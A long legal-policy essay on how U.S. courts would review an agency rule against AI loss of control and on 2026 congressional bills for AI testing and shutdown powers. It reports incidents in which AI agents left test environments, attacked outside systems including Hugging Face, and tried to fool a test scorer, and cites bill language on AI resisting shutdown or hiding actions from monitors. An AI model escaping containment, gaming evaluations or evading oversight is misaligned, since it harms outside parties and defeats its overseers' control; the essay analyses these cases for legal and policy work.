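In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's decision to relax limits on owning several news outlets in one market. The FCC had predicted that the change was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities, although its data had large gaps. It had repeatedly asked the public for evidence, received little that contradicted its view, and explained its prediction using the evidence it had. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the APA imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. An agency regulating AI should likewise ask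 developers for specific data in its proposal. Developers who withhold the data will find it harder to complain later that the record contains too little evidence.

*Loper Bright* does not appear to have weakened this kind of deference. In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed, without dissent, an appeals court that had rejected the environmental study for a Utah railroad because the study covered too little of the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* quotes the Court as saying that judges interpret statutes for themselves but apply a deferential standard when an agency exercises discretion that a statute grants. The law firm Fredrikson reads the decision as a sign that the Court does not currently intend to extend *Loper Bright* to factual issues.

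Litigants will dispute which of the two kinds of review applies. Emily Hammond, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, expects each side to call an issue purely legal or purely a matter of expertise, depending on which label helps it. One such issue would be whether "risk" covers a danger of unknown probability. *Seven County* also concerned a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so developers would argue that judges should look harder at a rule that orders companies to act. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, doubts the Court's consistency, because he sees it as increasingly hostile to agencies in other cases but always narrow in its reading of this environmental law.

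### Rules that fell for a missing step

#### A danger in theory only

In 1988 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) restricted what gas pipeline companies could tell their own marketing businesses, because inside information could help those businesses beat outside competitors. An appeals court upheld most of the restrictions because the danger made sense in theory and FERC had complaints and documented cases. FERC later extended the restrictions to pipelines' other affiliates, such as gas producers and processors. FERC had said compliance could cost the industry $240 million a year.

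In *National Fuel Gas Supply Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2006), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, struck down the extension for pipelines. He reviewed each piece of evidence and found no example of abuse by the newly covered affiliates. All but one of the documented cases from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) involved marketing affiliates, and the court had already rejected any link between the remaining case and the affiliate relationship. The supporting comments described only what "could" or "may" happen. FERC's lawyers argued that a lack of documented abuse did not mean none had occurred. Kavanaugh replied that the APA does not tolerate "that kind of truism" as the basis for such a rule.

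FERC had relied on both the theory and the record of abuse, so the rule fell when the record turned out to be empty. The court left open whether theory alone could ever be enough, but told FERC what it would have to explain if it tried:

- why a danger without documented cases justified such costly rules;
- why the existing procedure for individual complaints did not suffice;
- if this abuse was hard to detect, why people had detected it among marketing affiliates;
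- why the rule should cover affiliates that held no capacity on the pipeline, where the theoretical danger was weaker.

An AI agency could answer most of these questions better than FERC could. Complaints and lawsuits come after the harm, so they cannot repair a permanent loss of control. Detection can also fail, as it did for eleven days in the Hugging Face incident. The agency would have more trouble with the last question if it regulated every large model. The documented cases involve agents with computer access and strong hacking skills, and developers would say those cases prove nothing about a model that only answers questions.

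#### A collapse without a likelihood

*MetLife* is closer to AI in one respect, because it concerned a disaster that might never happen. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which may place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if serious financial distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". In December 2014, FSOC voted nine to one to designate MetLife, a large insurer, for this supervision.

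In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded FSOC's designation of MetLife. FSOC had said in its published guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. It instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and assessed only the effects, while insisting that it had changed nothing. Under *Fox*, an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. FSOC's lawyers said that a vulnerability analysis would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard, but Collyer found that FSOC had not offered this as a reason for departing from its guidance.

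FSOC had also never estimated the losses. It added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife, such as $30.6 billion in one type of security, without subtracting collateral. It then assumed that any losses would severely damage the economy. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

*MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, a note by the law firm Dechert, concludes that FSOC cannot base a designation on a speculative scenario without strong supporting analysis. That is a fair reading of the opinion's section on losses, but Judge Collyer did not hold that every agency must estimate the likelihood of a disaster. FSOC had to assess MetLife's vulnerability because it had promised to. On appeal, FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the statute allowed for the inherent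 uncertainty of financial crises. The *Academic Experts in Financial Regulation Amicus Brief* (2016) replied that FSOC had to consider likelihood. The government dropped the appeal in 2018, before the appeals court had resolved the dispute.

An AI agency should not promise a probability estimate it cannot produce. It should trace each step from a model's behavior to the harm and give a range of damage for each step. A list of hospitals and power grids that use AI would not be a prediction of harm, just as FSOC's list of exposures was not.

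#### Costs counted badly or not at all

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that helped large, long-term shareholders nominate company directors. The SEC had relied on two weak studies without properly addressing the many that pointed the other way. It had also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often when it described the benefits, but seldom when it estimated the costs. The court judged the SEC partly by a special statutory duty to consider efficiency and competition, but other agencies can also make inconsistent assumptions. An AI agency would do so if it assumed that its rule covered few models when estimating costs, but many when estimating the danger prevented.

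*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, which Congress told EPA to regulate if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to consider later when setting limits. It estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the quantifiable benefits of reducing these emissions would be at most $6 million a year. It also expected the limits to reduce soot, which would bring far larger benefits. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate at all, but did not require a formal analysis that puts a dollar value on every benefit and harm. An agency regulating AI under similar wording could therefore describe a catastrophe without putting a dollar value on it, but would need to explain why preventing it is worth the rule's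 cost.

### What the evidence on loss of control could prove

By October 2026, an agency could assemble five kinds of evidence that support different parts of a rule. A court would expect the agency to explain what each kind contributes.

The July incidents are the best evidence that the problem is real. They show that agents from two leading developers acted against outside parties without being told to, and that trained staff can miss the warning signs. Developers would answer that the agents ran with reduced safeguards, that people contained them, and that many of them were only trying to fool a test scorer. Those answers seriously weaken any claim that catastrophe is near, but they do little to weaken the case for a monitoring duty, because the effect on Hugging Face was the same whatever the agents' motive, and companies will keep testing models with reduced safeguards.

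The agency would also have to disclose the technical data behind its proposal in time for public comment. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule when it required the FCC to disclose parts of staff studies that the FCC had blacked out. METR's investigators saw material that OpenAI could keep private. If the agency based a finding on that material, it would have to publish enough for critics to test the finding, even though some details might help hackers. If it does not publish that much, it should base the finding on what METR and OpenAI have already published.

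Test results such as AISI's can show what agents do under stated conditions. Developers would point out that AISI ran one type of challenge under unusual conditions, and would cite the doubts of Uuk and colleagues about whether such results carry over to real use. *State Farm* helps an agency that relies on these tests, because White called the generalizability of field studies "precisely the type of issue" that belongs to an agency's expertise. But he was deferring to an agency that had refused to generalize, so an agency skeptical of the tests could cite the same passage. Whether or not it generalizes, the agency must explain why. Developers will probably also call the tests out of date, so the agency should explain why newer models share the features that produced the behavior.

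Developers' own risk ratings can help an agency answer a company that calls the danger imaginary. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies that grade their models' dangerous capabilities and set stricter safeguards for higher grades. A company with such a policy will struggle to deny the danger in court, though it can say that it adopted the ratings as a precaution and that each company uses its own scale. Some ratings would help the rule's opponents. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic judged the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe to be very low, though not negligible. An agency that quoted only the alarming ratings would be ignoring evidence against its case, and might also encourage companies to publish milder ones.

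An agency can cite the *International AI Safety Report* to show that concern about loss of control is scientifically respectable. This would matter most under a statute that lets the agency rely on reputable minority views. The agency's opponents would quote the report's judgment that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk, and the agency would have to explain how much the July incidents weakened that judgment. It would fail the *State Farm* test if it cited the report's warnings but omitted that judgment.

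### Forecasts that differ more than a hundredfold

Expert forecasts are the only evidence that estimates the probability of the catastrophe itself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified human inability to control the AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 percent, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, but a developer's lawyer would still use the result to argue that the answers depend on the wording.

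Careful discussion does not remove the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who held opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the skeptical group's 0.12 percent. The skeptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions. Those records may not carry over to AI. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the skeptics' sense of AI progress, but it doesn't prove that the worried group is right about existential catastrophe.

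Agencies have used expert judgment before. In 2006, EPA asked 12 experts how strongly fine soot affects death rates. But those experts were interpreting large studies of actual deaths, and forecasters of loss of control have no such studies.

If an agency averaged the AI forecasts and presented the result as the probability, a court might find the figure implausible. The agency could instead test whether its decision depends on which group is right. In the earlier break-even example, a $2 billion rule had to lower the chance of a disaster that kills one million people by 0.02 percentage points to break even. That is one-thousandth of the risk if the worried group's 20 percent forecast is right, and one-sixth if the skeptics' 0.12 percent is right. Both groups were forecasting something far worse than a million deaths, so this comparison favors the developers.

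The agency could then say that the rule is worthwhile under either forecast if testing and monitoring reduce the risk by at least a sixth. It would still need evidence from outside the forecasts that they do. If the disaster is 30 years away, a 7 percent discount rate raises the required reduction to 0.15 percentage points, which is more than the skeptics' estimate of the entire risk. The record would be more persuasive if the agency disclosed this unfavorable result itself instead of leaving the developers to find it.

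### How to write the findings

Agencies sometimes present a policy choice as if science had settled it, because judges defer most to science. The law professor Wendy Wagner named this habit the "science charade" in 1995. It would be dangerous for an AI rule, since developers could easily show that science has not settled the question. The agency should state separately what it observed, what it infers, and what it decided as a matter of policy. For example:

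> We cannot estimate the yearly probability of a permanent loss of control because the estimates we requested ranged too widely to support a single figure. We find that AI agents of the kind this rule covers have left their test environments and attacked outside systems. We infer that more capable agents with similar access could cause harm that operators could not readily stop. We give these events less weight for models in ordinary use because they occurred with safeguards reduced. We have decided that a monitoring duty is justified now because direct evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

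The finding would then explain why existing liability and cheaper alternatives, such as voluntary testing, are not enough. Under *State Farm*, an agency must address an obvious alternative that is already part of the debate, though it need not consider every imaginable one.

The agency should justify each duty separately. In *National Fuel*, Kavanaugh explained that when an agency relies on several reasons together and one fails, a court ordinarily strikes down the rule unless the court is certain that the agency would have adopted the rule anyway. The agency can make this outcome less likely by stating that the July incidents are enough reason to adopt the monitoring duty, even if a court rejects every prediction about catastrophe. It could defend the shutdown duty on separate grounds.

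The agency must also answer serious comments. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) among the Supreme Court's recent decisions that apply the *State Farm* approach. The Court suspended an air pollution rule because EPA had probably not properly answered the concern that its calculations might no longer hold if some states dropped out. Developers would raise a similar concern about an AI rule that does not cover foreign companies or openly published models, and a one-sentence dismissal would not be enough.

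When a court finds a flaw in an agency's explanation, it sometimes leaves the rule in force while the agency repairs its reasoning, depending on how serious the flaw is and how much disruption removing the rule would cause. An agency could argue for this by showing what would happen if monitoring stopped, but it cannot count on succeeding, because courts usually set unlawful rules aside.

### Choices that no reason settles

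Even an honest and complete record will leave some choices open. Suppose the evidence shows that models trained with more than 10^27 computing operations can be dangerous and that those below 10^25 are not. The agency must set a threshold between the two, but no evidence favors one point over another. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, discusses such choices in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015).

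Vermeule distinguishes a reason for choosing a particular option from a reason for making some choice. The agency may have no reason to prefer 10^26 to twice that number, but it has a good reason to pick a number, because companies must know whether the rule covers them. He argues that even flipping a coin can be rational in such a case. If a court demanded a reason for the exact number, the agency would have to invent one.

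Vermeule applies the argument to larger choices too. When nobody can assign probabilities, an agency may plan for the worst outcome, plan for the best, or give some weight to each. He thinks more than one of these attitudes can be rational, and the evidence may not show which is best. On this view, a court should uphold a cautious AI rule even if the agency cannot prove that caution is better than optimism.

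Critics can object that this leaves judges with nothing to review. Any agency could call its problem uncertain, choose whatever it liked and claim that no reason was possible, which is close to the recital that White rejected in *State Farm*. Vermeule answers that courts should still check whether the agency made a reasonable effort to gather information. But he also thinks they should defer to the agency on that question when nobody can tell whether more research would help. That deference could remove the last judicial check on rules about loss of control, because the most informative experiments may be impossible.

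The argument works well for deciding exactly where to set a threshold. Courts already accept it in practice. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency need not identify the best threshold with "pinpoint precision", as long as it explains how the threshold relates to its concerns. The argument is less convincing for deciding whether to regulate, because the next administration could switch from caution to optimism without any new evidence.

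Even if a court accepted Vermeule's view of that larger decision, it could still review whether the uncertainty is real, whether the agency addressed evidence that would reduce it, and whether the agency was consistent. An agency that assumes the worst about AI should explain why it does not also assume the worst about the medical advances its rule might delay.

### Whether the test will last

Pierce warns that the Supreme Court could weaken *State Farm*. The text of the APA requires much less explanation from agencies than that decision does. Kavanaugh wrote in his separate opinion in the 2008 FCC case that the duty to disclose technical data has no basis in that text, and Pierce thinks the same reasoning would apply to *State Farm*. When Congress passed the APA, the Supreme Court's most recent decision on arbitrariness, from 1935, had upheld a rule because the agency's lawyers could suggest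 a plausible justification, without requiring findings or evidence.

Pierce hopes the Court will keep the stronger test. He fears that without it each new president would reverse the last one's policies, greatly harming the economy and society. The justices have given little sign of abandoning it so far, and they relied on the duty to explain a change of position in a unanimous 2025 decision. If they returned to the 1935 standard, an agency could defend an AI rule with a much thinner record, and a later administration could repeal the rule just as easily.

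## Writing a statute that would support a loss-of-control rule

Congress could remove most of the obstacles to an AI rule by passing a statute written for the purpose. To support the imaginary testing-and-shutdown rule, the statute would need to:

- define loss of control and the models it covers, including those a company only tests or uses internally, so that the agency has clear authorization and need not argue that a model is a "product";
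- set the level of proof, for instance by letting the agency act on a danger it can reasonably anticipate, even if it cannot estimate the probability;
- specify whether the agency must weigh cost when it decides to regulate, when it chooses among measures, or not at all;
- tell the agency to define the terms that will need updating, since courts still respect discretion that Congress grants expressly;
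- require less proof for ordering a test than for halting a model, as the Toxic Substances Control Act does for chemicals;
- name the court that reviews the agency's decisions, the test it applies, and whether an order stays in force during a lawsuit.

Congress should also order the agency to act by a deadline, so that the White House cannot lawfully cancel the rule.

### Four proposals from 2026

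The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to judge their safeguards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules.

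The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to require certain companies to keep a working way to shut down their AI systems. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system the previous year.

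Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. The company has not published the text, but a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes duties to test models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluation.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a fourth proposal. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In mid-September, no text was public, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

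The proposals differ most in when the government could stop a model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by order | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
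| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | A judgment that the model is unsafe, on terms not yet published |

### Whether the triggers reach an unprecedented catastrophe

Under the Kill Switch Act, the department could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a broader power than the bill's text does, covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An incident would qualify, even if it was not catastrophic, if a system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal its developer or operator did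 not intend. The department could respond to a minor failure before it led to a disaster, but it could not act in time if a model's first serious failure was irreversible.

The bill's definition of loss of control may be too broad. Read literally, it could cover an AI customer-service agent that learns to close complaints without solving them. The department's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which would limit the harm from an overbroad definition.

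The duty to maintain a shutdown capability applies even if no incident has occurred. Congress would have decided that the capability is necessary, so the department would not need to find a significant risk first. This duty would supply half of the imaginary rule, but the bill contains no duty to test.

The trigger in the FRONTIER Act covers future harm, but it is unclear how soon that harm must be expected. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above its thresholds from a single incident, such as one in which the model evades the control of its developer or user. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the harm is ten years away, so Commerce could act against a danger with no known date. Developers would argue that Congress used "imminent"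 to mean harm that is about to happen. A court would decide between these readings without deferring to Commerce.

If the sponsors want the broader reading, they should state that the harm itself need not be imminent and say whether a risk can be "foreseeable and material" when nobody can estimate its probability. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries makes the risk easier to prove, because Commerce could rely on a plausible attack on a hospital network without predicting a global disaster.

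Another provision of the bill brings back the difficulties of cost-benefit analysis. Outside evaluators must judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions because expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ widely. It would be easier for them to judge whether the safeguards meet technical standards that Commerce has set, such as a limit on how long staff take to detect and stop an escaped agent.

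Anthropic's draft has much the same damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act and also covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. The government could still act, because the trigger is a future risk. The requirement that the risk be near-term is harder to meet, because nobody can say when a catastrophic loss of control would happen.

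The draft would also require the government to persuade a judge before halting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order takes effect before a court reviews it, and the company must then show that it was unlawful. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a sudden order like the one Anthropic received in June, but it would slow the government's response in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

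The Senate's duty of care might suit an unprecedented danger better than any fixed threshold, because reasonable care normally depends on how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. The duty would also leave courts to decide case by case what developers must do. But Stan reports that Cruz said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covers only those, it will not support a loss-of-control rule.

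### The Hugging Face breach and the testing exclusion

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover a similar event. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and its definition of loss of control repeats that exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

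OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of that test. Homeland Security could reply that the Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would then rely on the words "other structured testing", which don't require a controlled environment. The department's reading seems better, because Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. But the department could not settle the question by regulation, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of the companies and technology covered, not the definition of an incident.

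It is also unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased prototype. Broadband Breakfast reads it as limited to systems offered to third parties. The text could be read more broadly, because it uses sales to identify covered companies but only the cost of computing to identify covered technology. OpenAI sells other models, so the department could argue that the prototype belongs to a covered company and that its computing cost is high enough to qualify.

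The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers provoke dangerous behavior in tests so that they can correct it, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report each time they succeeded. The drafters could still protect this testing by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment and does not affect anyone else's systems.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for tests is narrower, applying only to deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A developer must report a loss of control to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, even if it caused no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay whose author claims no legal training, interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. It also notes that the government could learn about small incidents but act only on large ones. To halt the model after a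 breach like the Hugging Face one, Commerce would have to show that a repeat could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### Discretion, cost and review in the House bills

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", and no provision expressly directs Commerce to define it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". A judge would therefore have to choose among definitions that range from an everyday malfunction to permanent escape. Congress could give that choice to Commerce by adding one sentence to the Act.

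The bill lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Commerce would need a new act of Congress to extend the rules to those models. The bill also tells Commerce to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible if the number can only rise. The introduced text also has smaller drafting errors, such as referring to lettered subsections of the definitions, which are numbered.

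Neither bill makes the role of cost clear. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce update its rules as it finds "necessary or appropriate", and the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that similar words required the agency to consider cost. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider burdens on small businesses and disruption of critical infrastructure, but does not mention the wider costs of a shutdown capability.

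Both bills set short deadlines. Commerce would have 180 days to write most of its rules, and Homeland Security would have 90. A comment period of 30 to 60 days would use up much of Homeland Security's time, and courts usually don't let an agency skip public comment just because its deadline is tight. Congress could avoid the problem by authorizing temporary rules that take effect while the agency considers comments.

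An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would pass through several stages:

1. The Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The company may request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.
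4. The company may challenge the final order in federal court in Washington, under the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

Until Commerce issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. If Commerce let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a company might never get a ruling on whether Commerce had followed the statute. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could end without such a ruling. The sponsors could fix this by allowing a quick hearing before a judge while the provisional order is in force.

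The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter, because Commerce justified the letter by citing the risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order and 60 days to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. The bill doesn't specify what test the court would apply.

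The FRONTIER Act could also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, a ban its sponsors aimed at laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. The ban has no delayed starting date, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up federal incident reporting, and developers would have at least a year to publish their plans. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

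### How much power Congress may hand over

Any such statute must satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate power if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has only twice struck down a delegation to federal officials for lacking one, both times in 1935.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gave the justices a chance to tighten that test. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set neither a rate nor a maximum for these payments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, using projections from the private company that administers the fund. An appeals court held that this combination gave away too much of Congress's power.

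The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress had limited the FCC by requiring payments "sufficient" to support the program, which barred the agency from collecting more than the program needed. Congress had also described who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund could support. She rejected the argument that a law raising money needs a numerical cap, since Congress could meet that requirement by setting a cap too high to limit anything. The private company's role was lawful because it only advised the FCC, which made the decisions.

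An earlier case, *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), is even more useful to an agency when the probability of harm is unknown. The Court upheld a statute requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards that are "requisite to protect the public health". It held that Congress must give substantial guidance for rules that affect the whole economy, but need not specify exactly how much harm is too much.

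The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly pass this test, because it specifies the danger, sets thresholds for death and damage, and limits how long an order lasts. A statute that only told an agency to "make AI safe" would be more likely to fail. The bill's role for private evaluators is probably lawful too, for the reason Kagan gave about the FCC's administrator. The evaluators would report on safeguards and recommend changes, but only the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop.

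Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would tighten the doctrine. In his view, Congress must make the important policy choices itself, but it may let officials fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule Congress has written. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power might survive even this test, because an order depends on a finding of fact. The Act's instruction to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would be harder to defend, because Gorsuch could say Congress should have made that policy choice itself.

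The three dissenters would need two more votes. Chief Justice John Roberts joined a similar dissent by Gorsuch in 2019, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh later wrote that Gorsuch's argument deserved further consideration. But both joined the majority in 2025. In a separate opinion, Kavanaugh defended the existing test, partly because the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference already limit agencies. He was more concerned about delegations to officials whom the President cannot remove, but the House bills give their powers to cabinet departments.

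### The case for and against broad delegation

The best argument for broad delegation is that a detailed statute can quickly become outdated. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act uses it again three years later, although developers have since become more efficient. An agency that could lower the threshold might respond to a new kind of model within months, while Congress might act only after a disaster.

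Opponents fear that officials would misuse the power to stop a company's main product, a reasonable concern after the August ruling against the Pentagon for punishing Anthropic. Officials who dislike regulation could also use broad discretion to weaken a rule, such as by defining loss of control so narrowly that no incident qualifies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports a different objection from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who argues that companies can police themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would cause the country to lose its lead over China.

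Officials can exercise this power even if Congress refuses to delegate it. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a commentary on the June export controls that Commerce had in effect created a licensing regime without a law designed for one, and that Congress urgently needs to pass legislation. A statute requiring written findings, time limits and court review would constrain officials more than the export law did.

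Discretion is easiest to justify on technical matters, such as how to test a model and which models to cover, and hardest to justify when it lets one official shut down one company. Congress could therefore give the agency wide discretion over testing and monitoring, but attach strict conditions to any order halting a model.

### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced.

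The FRONTIER Act was introduced on July 23 and was referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote it, may now disagree about it. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that Trahan had not yet released the revised text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according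 to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to promote it in January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18.

The Senate draft's prospects are less certain because Thune will no longer lead the majority or Cruz chair the Commerce Committee. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, a brief summary of Punchbowl's reporting, attributes an earlier delay to Anthropic. The company reportedly wanted public disclosure of risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The account is second-hand, but the objection to that power is consistent with Anthropic's preference for strict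 limits on when the government can halt a model.

Some members of the incoming majority want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Crowell & Moring reports that their definition of superintelligence includes a system's ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. A ban based on what a model can do would not require an incident or imminent danger, so it would address an unprecedented catastrophe more directly than the four other proposals. It would also impose far greater costs on developers before anyone had proved the danger.

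Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster of any of these bills. President Trump, who called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September, can also veto them. If every member voted and all Democrats supported an override, it would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.
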